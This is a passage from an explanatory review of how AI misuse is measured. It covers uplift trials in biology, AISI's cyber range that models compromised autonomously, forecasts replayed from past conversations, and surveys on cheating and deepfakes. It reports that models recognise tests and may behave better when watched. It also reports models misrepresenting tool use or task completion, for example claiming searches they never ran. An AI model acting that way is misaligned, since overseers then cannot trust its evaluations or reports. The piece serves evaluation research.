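Other conditions lower the estimate. A test may last a few days, while a state-backed hacking group can work on one target for months. Testers can try only the methods they know, and users may discover better ones after release.

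Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of traditional tests, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It mistook only 5.38% of real conversations for tests. In tests of whether the model would scheme or cheat, it reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62–76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

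If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will understate how often it misbehaves in real use. But the tests in this experiment covered scheming, cheating, coding and mathematics, not requests from criminals. The experiment shows that models can usually recognise an artificial test, but not how much more often they refuse a harmful request because they have recognised one.

A test with expert testers and no safeguards probably overstates what a casual offender would achieve with a public chatbot, but it may understate what a patient, well-funded group would achieve, because such a group has its own experts and far more time than the testers. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

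### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Testing a model alone doesn't show whether a person can do anything with its answers. Uplift trials test this by giving the model to some participants and not others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word already suggests that the model helps.

Researchers also have to decide what kind of help to measure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) gives the example of a lone, unskilled offender with few resources, for whom uplift might mean being able to complete a procedure with poor materials and no new equipment. A trial in a well-stocked laboratory would not measure this kind of uplift.

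Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. All participants first received four hours of training in using language models.

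Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to complete five tasks modelled on producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and received objectives but no instructions. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

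Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. One more success in the group with models would have made the two rates nearly equal.

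The interval is this wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result from such a trial is weak evidence against moderate uplift, though it makes a large effect unlikely.

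The partial results look somewhat better for the models. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days earlier. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate uses more of the data than the main result does, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

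The models helped participants less than the models' biology exam scores would suggest. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded a picture to a model, though doing so might have helped them judge whether cells were healthy.

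This result supports only the conclusion that, in mid-2025, chatbots did not turn beginners into competent virus-makers within eight weeks. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised separate tasks rather than completing one project from start to finish, so the result doesn't show whether a beginner could complete a real project, with or without a model. It also doesn't cover trained biologists, who can judge a model's advice and have less trouble with the manual work.

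The result applies least well to newer models. GPT-5 became available to participants only two weeks before the study ended, and the best models of late 2026 are several generations newer. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with added software or laboratory automation. Even a moderate effect could matter when the potential harm is catastrophic. If a model made each attempt 1.42 times as likely to succeed, and the number of attempts and the severity of harm stayed the same, expected harm would rise by 42%.

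Zhang and colleagues tested novices with models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but on problems that participants could solve at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models. Another 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks either with or without models. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants using models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

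This whole interval lies just above the one from the laboratory, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The models were similar, so they probably don't explain it either. Most likely, something other than a lack of written answers held most people back in the laboratory. If they had lacked only correct information, the fourfold gain on written questions should have appeared in the laboratory work as well. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different outcomes in different people. But it is a good reason not to treat a model's biology score, or even a beginner's score with its help, as the chance of making something dangerous.

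Nearly 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dual-use work despite the models' safeguards. This figure is self-reported, not based on a check of what they received, but it suggests that the safeguards on mid-2025 models would have changed the result less than one might assume.

### An attack on a simulated company network

Hacking needs no manual skill, so testers can let a model attempt a whole attack by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, does this on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the results on its hardest range so far.

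Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Nobody planted a way in for the models, whose only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network.

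GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve successes in a row leave little room for luck. If the true chance of success were below 78%, such a streak would have at most about a 5% chance of occurring. But this is the chance of success on one network under one set of conditions, and several of those conditions made the attack easier. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

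- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no human or AI response to an intrusion.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended.

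The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations use cloud services to manage identities and security. It had no real users and none of the outdated systems found in real networks. The effect of these differences is harder to judge, because a real company's cloud services might stop an attacker, but its old systems and careless employees might let one in.

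AISI pointed out that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could all improve the models' results. A criminal group might have all three, but it would also face defenders who respond to alarms, and no run tested the models against such defenders.

The main finding holds despite the weaknesses in the set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so the range was not easy enough for every recent model to solve. In an earlier test, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed a weaker range called "The Last Ones", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. That range had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Success on Zero Energy only months later is strong evidence that models have become much better at carrying out complete attacks on their own.

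Even a success rate of 100% applies only to the tasks tested. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's suite, which uses real systems, or 38%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved nothing on Zero Energy, solved 34, or 15%. Both results suggest a large improvement, but neither percentage measures the chance that an attack on an ordinary company would succeed.

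Combining the Zero Energy result with Astra's refusal rate also would not give an estimate of how often public users could carry out such an attack. A long attack requires many replies from the model, and an attacker who meets a refusal may try again or may lose their account. Neither test measured how often an attacker would complete the attack under these conditions.

AISI's result also does not measure how much uplift the models provide, because no group of human attackers attempted the same network with and without them. A skilled intruder might have broken in unaided, though perhaps for much more than $168. The low cost does suggest that more people could afford to try, but the test does not measure how many would.

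Differences in the models, users and tasks help explain the contrast with the biology trial. Hong and colleagues tested 2025 models with beginners who had to do delicate manual work. AISI tested much newer models that worked alone on a problem they could solve entirely with software. Zero Energy is therefore not evidence that beginners can now make viruses. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were a null result like the biology trial's, and within one generation they were no longer a good guide to what OpenAI's models could do.

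### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Simulated deployment tries to avoid artificial requests. Williams and colleagues randomly select users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and discard everything after each selected message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for previously undescribed kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. The share of bad replies in each category is the forecast for that category. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations to check the forecasts.

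Because the messages come from real users, they contain few signs that the new model is being tested. Three measures of test awareness differed by at most a factor of 2.6 between simulated and real conversations.

Several of Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4 were very close. They predicted 15.9 cases of violent wrongdoing per 100,000 responses and found 15.9. For non-violent wrongdoing, they predicted 12.0 and found 11.4. Their forecasts were less accurate for sexual content involving minors (7.9 predicted, 12.3 found) and extremism (1.3 predicted, 4.6 found). Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Simulated deployment correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, compared with seven for Challenging Prompts.

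However, simulated deployment was not significantly more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simpler assumption was more accurate in 9 of the 20 categories. Simulated deployment helped mainly when rates changed substantially, and was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where they did. That is still useful, because a provider most needs a warning when rates are about to change.

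Williams and colleagues registered predictions before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved their method and registered new predictions before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in the comparison figures. They therefore do not present their method's statistical advantage over Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047) as a confirmed result.

The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They also isolated the effect of using an older model's conversations, which never exceeded a factor of about 2.5.

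Only the provider has recent conversations to replay. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, the public collection of older chats. They took about 100,000 conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and graded the replies in 19 categories, including biological risk.

For the three most recent models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that the predicted rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. A prediction of 10 cases per 100,000 would thus usually mean a real rate between about 1 and 110 per 100,000.

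That is precise enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, which is impressive for conversations that are two to three years old, but it is too rough to detect most changes between models. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Predictions based on WildChat were poor in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to AI agents, such as lying about tool use and misrepresenting whether a task is complete. Raw errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. Since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11, a few extreme misses probably account for much of this difference. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

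These categories concern misbehaviour by the model rather than misuse by a person. The failure also matters for misuse, because many of the most serious hacking cases in Anthropic's reports involved coding agents, and an outside auditor who replayed WildChat would find hardly any such conversations.

Williams and colleagues made progress on this problem using about 120,000 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A second model imitated real tools' replies, using the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use. Another model then tried to tell the simulated continuations from the real ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the sessions came from OpenAI's own employees and probably contained few attempts at extortion.

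The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show whether a fraudster who is refused would reword the request or give up. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but they measured rates across all users. Determined misusers are a tiny share of those users and have more reason than most to persist.

The most important limit for forecasting misuse comes from the use of past conversations. The rate of bad replies depends on what people ask and on how the model answers:

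rate of bad replies = sum over all kinds of request of (share of conversations × chance of a bad reply)

Simulated deployment measures how likely the new model is to give a bad reply, but takes the share of each kind of request from the old model's users. It therefore cannot account for new misusers, or new aims among existing ones. Suppose requests for help with a network attack rise from one in 100,000 conversations to one in 10,000 because the new model is much better at such attacks. Even if the simulation predicted the model's replies perfectly, the actual rate of bad replies to these requests would be ten times the forecast.

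Williams and colleagues saw no shift of this size between their GPT-5 models, and they caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to step changes in what a model can do. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy may be such a change. Someone who wanted to break into a well-defended company had little reason to keep asking Sol for help, so a replay of Sol's conversations would contain few of the requests they might now make to Astra.

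## Surveys of users, offenders and victims

Simulated deployment replays what one company's customers have already typed. In a survey, researchers can ask people about any tool they have used, including models that run on their own computers, and about what others have done to them. But they have to rely on people to know the answers and give them honestly.

Surveys about misuse collect admissions, reports from victims and opinions, which are easy to confuse. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) contains all three. Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024. Two percent admitted having made a fake nude image of someone else, 6% said that someone had made one depicting them, and 84% thought such images harm the person shown. The last figure measures opinion and doesn't show how many such images exist.

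Some surveys collect only opinions. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans stories about a fictional chatbot and asked what could go wrong. Participants knew that chatbots make things up, but often overlooked problems in how companies collect and use data. These results are useful for public education, but they don't measure how often people misuse chatbots.

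### How answers become a rate

For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, by Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. Respondents were told that AI can swap the faces of pornographic actors for other people's. Of the respondents, 2.2% said they had been victims of such "deepfake pornography" and 1.8% admitted perpetrating it in some form.

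The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender and location, so that answers from underrepresented groups counted for more. Weighting corrects only for characteristics that researchers can compare with official statistics, and there are none on who makes deepfakes, so it can't correct for offenders who don't take part. Umbach and colleagues told people the topic at the start and let them leave at any time, as research ethics require. Suppose 3% of the people invited have made a deepfake, and half of that 3% leave while everyone else stays. The survey would find a rate of about 1.5%, even if everyone who stayed answered truthfully.

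Thorn had to recruit its 13- to 17-year-olds through parents or other caregivers, whose consent was ethically required. A teenager who thinks a parent might see the answers has good reason not to admit to misuse. Teenagers whose parents pay little attention to what they do online may also be less likely to take part.

Students have similar worries. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) surveyed undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam. The survey was distributed by the students' schools, which regularly warn them that they can be expelled for repeated cheating, including with AI. Adnin and colleagues (2025) describe how students hide their AI use from teachers, some of whom lower grades for undisclosed use.

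Fear of exposure lowers the reported rate of misuse, but boasting can raise it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the economist Alex Imas agreed that employees might exaggerate their AI use if their employers want them to use it. A teenager might also falsely claim, as a joke, to have made a deepfake.

Surveys are also subject to memory errors. Thorn asked whether people had *ever* made a deepfake. That question doesn't require them to remember dates, but it measures change poorly because it still counts people who stopped years ago. A question about the past 12 months measures recent behaviour better, but people may include something they did 14 months ago.

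### Why careless answers matter so much

Some respondents click through a survey without reading it. If they choose yes or no at random, half of them will say yes to any question. Suppose 0.2% of people have really done something and 1% of respondents answer at random:

reported rate = 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.7%

The survey's estimate is three and a half times the true rate, and about five in seven of the people who say yes are careless respondents. A classifier's false alarms cause the same problem. Careless answers hardly affect estimates of common behaviour. If 60% of people use AI, the same survey would give an estimate of 59.9%.

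In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, 1.8% of respondents admitted perpetration, a figure that could arise entirely from 3.6% of respondents answering at random. The share answering at random was probably smaller, because YouGov removed bots and people who answered too fast, and checked the open-text answers by hand. But someone who clicked at random at a normal speed could still pass all of these checks. The survey is therefore good evidence that perpetration was uncommon among adults who take online surveys, but weak evidence of the actual rate.

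Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, used a cleverer check, listing five AI tools that do not exist and asking students which ones they had used. Another check gave students six statements and asked how many were true. Only the fifth was, so the right answer was 1, but many students in the pilot answered 5. They had apparently read the question but given the position of the true statement. Newton accepted their answers and reworded the question. Misunderstanding can therefore look like carelessness, and a researcher who excludes everyone who fails such a check may lose some attentive people.

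### Cheating with AI

Surveys have studied students more than any other group of possible misusers, partly because students are easy to reach. The cheating rate they report depends heavily on what the question counts as cheating. Beale (2025), in *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI*, cites a survey in which 39% of students admitted using AI to answer exam or quiz questions and 7% to having it write entire assignments.

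When researchers ask students whether they have used AI to "cheat", the students must decide for themselves what counts as cheating. Newton surveyed UK undergraduates in August 2024 and asked 733 of them directly whether they had used AI tools to cheat in the past 12 months. Of these, 8.9% said yes, and another 9.4% said they had used the tools but did not know whether it was cheating. Yet 85% of all the students surveyed agreed that they knew their university's rules on AI.

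Newton also asked the students what they had done. One dyslexic student had AI turn research notes into first drafts, then rewrote the drafts, and called this cheating. Another asked ChatGPT for an essay plan and did not call it cheating. A university might well judge the first student more leniently than the second.

The 2025 study *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* left the word "cheating" out of its list of uses because students might not want to apply it to themselves, and asked how ethical they felt their use was. This probably makes students more willing to answer, but those who consider their use ethical may still have broken the rules.

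The largest survey of student cheating with AI covered more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public research universities in the United States. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues ran it in spring 2024 and published the results in *Science* in May 2026. Chirikov told Maya Kapoor of UC Berkeley that the survey used an indirect question to make honest answers easier. At least 9% of the students who used AI had cheated with it. About two-thirds of all students used AI, so those who cheated with it made up about 6% of the whole sample.

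The question was whether students had submitted AI-generated content as their own work, knowing that it might not be allowed. Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell criticise this wording in Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (2026) because it leaves out students who use AI to pick answers in multiple-choice tests, which are common in large biology courses. The survey found that only 5% of biology students cheated, and they suspect the low figure may reflect the kind of work biology students hand in rather than greater honesty. This is a strong objection to ranking subjects by cheating rate, but it matters less for the overall figure, which Chirikov already describes as conservative.

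Chan and Brownell also consider the data too old to guide teaching in 2026. In Chirikov's survey, almost 40% of students used AI at least monthly. The blogger levon003 (2026) reports in *Research paper* that by spring 2026, 84% of students in a survey by Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher used it at least weekly. That survey covered a single university, so the two figures don't measure a trend exactly, but use has clearly grown a lot.

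Cheating may have grown as students used AI more often. Chirikov found that 26% of daily users had cheated, compared with 7% of monthly users. If frequent use leads students to cheat, the 2026 rate should be much higher than 9%. But students who are inclined to cheat may simply use AI more often, so new daily users could be less likely to cheat than earlier ones. Chirikov says the survey data cannot be used to determine which explanation is correct.

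*Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) surveyed 4,354 students at six US high schools about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release and concluded that AI had not altered the pattern of academic dishonesty. Some students may have replaced copying from a friend with copying from a chatbot, which would increase cheating with AI without increasing cheating overall. However, the study also found that students' views of acceptable AI use were changing. Students who stop regarding something as cheating will also stop reporting it, so the reported total could look stable even if more students were handing in work that was not their own.

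### Sexual deepfakes

Umbach and colleagues' figures are from 2023, and later surveys have focused more on young people, who may have easier access to the tools and more classmates to target. In its 2024 survey, Thorn asked respondents, "Have you ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else?" Twenty-four, or about 2%, said yes. Another 1% preferred not to answer, so the rate would be about 3% if all of them had done it.

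The word "technology" also covers more than AI. Some of the 24 named an app for generating AI images, but others named Photoshop or Canva. They gave a dare, curiosity and revenge for bullying as motives, and 70% had downloaded the app they used from their device's app store. Such details are hard to get elsewhere, because a provider's logs rarely show why someone wanted an image. But with 24 people, the 70% could easily be 50% or 85% in a larger sample, and Thorn treats these results as directional.

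Far more people report knowing about such images than making them. In a 2023 Thorn survey of 1,040 minors aged 9 to 17, 11% reported that peers had used AI to generate nudes of other children. Because many children can know of the same offender, this figure can be much higher than the share who make such images, even if offenders answered the later survey truthfully. If one pupil in a school of 500 makes a deepfake and 50 others hear of it, 10% of pupils know of an offender, although only 0.2% have made a deepfake.

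Reports about real images show the same gap. In a 2025 report by Thorn, one in six minors said that someone had shown or sent them another person's nudes without that person's consent, but only 3% admitted passing such images on. This gap is consistent with under-reporting but doesn't measure it, because some of the 3% may have sent an image to a whole class.

Reports of victimisation have different errors, because people depicted in a deepfake learn of it only if someone shows it to them or tells them about it. Of the 24 people in Thorn's survey who had made deepfakes, 27% had never shared the image with anyone, and only 26% had shared it with the person depicted. Thorn therefore asked people whether they were victims "to the best of your knowledge" and expects the 6% who said they were to be an underestimate.

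Careless and joking answers push the figure up instead, and there is some sign of them. Among 13- and 14-year-olds, 10% of boys reported being victims, compared with 4% of girls, although 74% of the makers said they had depicted females. *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries* (Henry, Beard and Berryessa, 2024) also found that men reported more victimisation and perpetration than women. If boys and men were more likely to answer at random or for fun, their reported rates of both would rise.

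Blackmailers may instead be singling out boys, or the result could be due to chance, since 10% of the boys in that age group is only about 15 people. Thorn recommends further research into young boys' experiences, and until that is done, the figure for them is too uncertain to guide decisions about whom to protect.

Deepfakes are still a small part of image-based sexual abuse. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) reports that almost a quarter of respondents in a multinational survey had experienced at least one form of this abuse. Threats to share images were the most common form, and the creation of altered images was the least common. The survey probably understates altered images more than threats, because victims always know about a threat but may never learn that somebody altered a photograph of them.

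### Fraud victims and professional criminals

Victims of AI-assisted fraud usually know they lost money but rarely know which tools the fraudster used. Targets of the "Date Bait" scam could not have told from its Telegram messages that ChatGPT had helped write them, and participants in Gressel and colleagues' texting trial mistook a language model for a person. If asked whether an AI had ever manipulated them, these people would have said no.

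Survey respondents can also report AI scams that involved no AI. In 2023, the security-software company McAfee reported that a quarter of about 7,000 adults in seven countries had some experience of AI voice scams: 10% said it had happened to them and 15% said it had happened to someone they knew. Of those who had been targeted themselves, 77% said they had lost money. That would mean one adult in 13 had lost money to a cloned voice by early 2023, which is hard to believe. Respondents who had received an ordinary scam call had no way to check whether the voice was synthetic, and the survey's subject might have led them to assume it was.

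It would be better to ask people only about the fraud, not about whether AI was used. Suppose 2% of adults say they lost money to a romance scam last year, and investigators find AI in 30% of the scam operations they examine. If the operations examined are typical, and those using AI have as many victims on average as the rest, then about 0.6% of adults lost money to an AI-assisted romance scam. The estimate still depends on an uncertain 30%, but people can say whether they lost money, and investigators can look for evidence of AI.

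Surveys of the general population almost never reach the people who run these scams. Suppose 1,000 of a country's 50 million adults work in AI-assisted fraud. A random sample of 16,693 adults, the size of the ten-country survey, would contain none of them about 72% of the time. If it did contain one who confessed, that confession could not be told apart from the roughly 83 false ones given by the 1% of respondents who answered at random.

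Real samples are even less likely to include professional criminals, who have little reason to join a survey panel, or workers in scam compounds, who may not be free to do so. Interviews like those by Gressel and colleagues can reach these workers, but they cannot show how many scammers use AI, because nobody has a list of all scam workers from which to draw a random sample. Surveys are much better at measuring misuse by ordinary people, such as students and teenagers, than by organised groups.

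### Randomised response

Some survey methods let researchers ask about sensitive conduct without learning what any one person did. The statistician Stanley Warner published the first, randomised response, in 1965. In a survey about deepfakes, each respondent would use a spinner that only they can see. It would land on "I have made a sexual deepfake" with probability p, and otherwise on "I have never made a sexual deepfake". The respondent would then say whether the statement is true, without revealing which one came up.

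People who have made a deepfake say yes when they get the first statement, and everyone else says yes when they get the second. So

observed yes-rate = p × true rate + (1 − p) × (1 − true rate)

If p is 0.7 and 34% of people say yes, then 0.34 = 0.3 + 0.4 × true rate, so the true rate is 10%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction for a test with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity, except that the researcher added the errors on purpose and knows their rate exactly.

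The errors protect the respondent. In this example, a person who says yes has only about a 21% chance of having made a deepfake, compared with 10% for anyone in the sample. The errors also make the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 17%, whereas direct questions to 1,000 honest people would give about 8% to 12%. Randomised response would need about 16 times as many people to match that precision.

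Surveys need large samples to measure rare behaviour precisely. To estimate a true rate of 0.2% with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, a researcher would need a simple random sample of about 8,000 respondents.

The method also fails if people don't follow the instructions. An innocent person who gets the statement "I have never made a sexual deepfake" has to answer yes, which can feel like a confession. If 10% of respondents say no whatever the spinner shows, the yes-rate falls from 34% to 30.6%, and the estimate drops from 10% to 1.5%. Researchers who study AI cheating have preferred a technique that is easier to explain.

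### List experiments

In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. The control group sees a list of harmless statements, and the treatment group sees the same list plus one sensitive statement. Everyone reports only *how many* of the statements are true for them. If the control group averages 2.10 and the treatment group 2.22, researchers estimate from the difference of 0.12 that the sensitive statement is true for 12% of people.

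*Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies list experiments to language models instead of people, notes that the method traditionally needs large samples. This is mainly because people's answers to the harmless statements vary. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each group contains 1,000 people, the 95% interval around the 12% runs from about 3% to 21%. Measuring a rate of about 2%, like the one for deepfake creation, to within one percentage point would take roughly 77,000 people per group.

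Nguyen and Goto used this technique in May 2023 with 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates. The control group saw four statements about things such as having received a top mark or planning to take summer courses. A second group saw the same four plus one about having cheated with ChatGPT, and a third saw the four plus one about intending to cheat with it. The researchers then asked the control group directly about both cheating and intending to cheat with ChatGPT.

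Newton ran a similar experiment with UK students from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research anonymously. The direct and indirect answers compare as follows, with intervals calculated from the standard errors that the studies report:

| Behaviour | Asked directly | List experiment | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has cheated with ChatGPT (Nguyen and Goto) | 9.6% | 23.7% | 14.0 (0 to 28) |
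| Intends to cheat with ChatGPT (Nguyen and Goto) | 22.5% | 21.6% | −0.9 (−15 to 13) |
| Cheated with AI in the past 12 months (Newton) | 8.9% | 21.9% | 13.1 (0 to 26) |

In both countries, asking indirectly gave an estimate of past cheating about two and a half times as high as asking directly. Each result alone only just excludes no difference. When Nguyen and Goto adjusted for students' characteristics and schools, their estimate fell to 20.4%, and the interval around the gap then included zero. But nearly the same result in two different countries is more convincing than either study alone. The average of the two gaps is about 13.5 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 23.

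Respondents who answer the list at random inflate its estimate. People who pick a number at random from 0 to 4 will average 2, and those who pick from 0 to 5 will average 2.5. Every 1% of respondents who do this adds about half a percentage point to the estimate, just as random answers do with a yes-or-no question. To explain the Vietnamese gap, about a third of students would have had to answer the list at random but not the direct question. That should also have raised the estimate for intending to cheat, which did not rise.

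Newton's design avoids this problem, perhaps by accident. A student who answers 0 or 7 to a list of seven statements reveals whether they cheated, so Newton combined those answers into a single option, "0 or 7", and counted it as 0. This gave both groups seven options with the same average, so random clicks could only pull the estimate towards zero. Careless answering is therefore unlikely to explain the UK result.

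List experiments and similar techniques sometimes also confuse people or make a question seem *more* sensitive, according to *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how people misreport sensitive matters. A statement about cheating stands out in a list about summer courses and top marks, and a suspicious student may leave it out of the count. Nguyen and Goto tested whether the extra statement changed answers to the others and found no sign that it had.

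The technique is least reliable for small groups. Nguyen and Goto report that 30.1% of male students in their first two years had cheated, and that the gap between the sexes in those years was 40.1 percentage points, which implies that −10% of the women had cheated. Impossible figures like this are a normal result of random error in small samples. The other subgroup figures are also too unreliable to guide university policy, although the paper recommends stricter management of several groups.

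Indirect questions also do not solve the problem of definitions. Newton estimated that 26% of students who used AI had cheated with it, while Chirikov's survey, which also asked indirectly in the same year, found at least 9%. Newton's figure is imprecise, but its 95% interval starts at about 12%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The surveys covered different countries, and Newton let students decide what counted as cheating, while Chirikov's question described a particular act.

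### What students say about their peers

Surveys can also reduce embarrassment by asking people about others. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago had noticed that surveys of AI use in the same setting could disagree by up to 40 percentage points, and they wanted to know whether embarrassment could be the reason. For *Underreporting of AI use* (2024), they surveyed 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% reported using AI themselves, compared with about 90% for their peers.

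The reasoning is that the two figures should agree if the students are typical of their university. Ling and colleagues also asked students to explain the gap and concluded from their answers that wanting to look good was a key cause. Kale told The Hechinger Report that students don't want their peers to think they are dishonest or unable to do the work.

But students may also overestimate their peers' use. They notice the classmate who has ChatGPT open in a lecture more than the one taking notes by hand, and they read in the news that everyone uses AI. If the true rate was 75%, students under-reported their own use and overestimated their peers' use by 15 points each. The survey can't distinguish this from a true rate of 60% or 90%. The students' explanations are some evidence of shame, but they are also self-reports.

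The study also measured AI use, which many courses allow, rather than cheating. Students probably have more to hide when they have broken a rule, so they could under-report cheating by a larger proportion. The list experiments also suggest this, as does an Australian study of an older form of cheating. According to *Research*, a post in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet, two and a half times as many students in that study admitted buying and submitting ghost-written assignments when they had an incentive to tell the truth.

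This evidence is strong enough to assume that direct questions underestimate AI cheating, at least where students fear punishment. But it does not justify multiplying every survey figure by two and a half. In the Vietnamese study, students were as willing to admit an intention to cheat when asked directly as when asked through a list, and people who make sexual deepfakes may hide it more than students hide cheating. For such rare conduct, false admissions from careless respondents could also outnumber the true ones withheld out of shame, so surveys might overstate or understate how common it is.

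## Behaviours measured by both surveys and usage logs

Researchers can check the accuracy of survey answers against records of what the same people did. They rarely have both for misuse, but they have had both for phone and social media use for years. Studies of phone and social media use show how much survey answers can differ from logs even when people have little to hide.

### Screen time

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled studies that asked people how much they used digital media and also logged their use. In 66 comparisons with a combined sample of 52,007, reported and logged use correlated at 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42), so one measure accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. Scores on questionnaires about problematic use correlated less strongly with logged use, at 0.25.

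The errors had no consistent direction. In 49 comparisons of group averages, people reported too much in 23, too little in 23, and came within 5% of the logged figure in only three. Overall, reported averages were 1.21 times the logged ones, but the confidence interval runs from 0.94 to 1.54, and results varied too much between studies for 1.21 to be a reliable correction for surveys. The logs also contain errors, because some tracking software counts an app in the background as active use.

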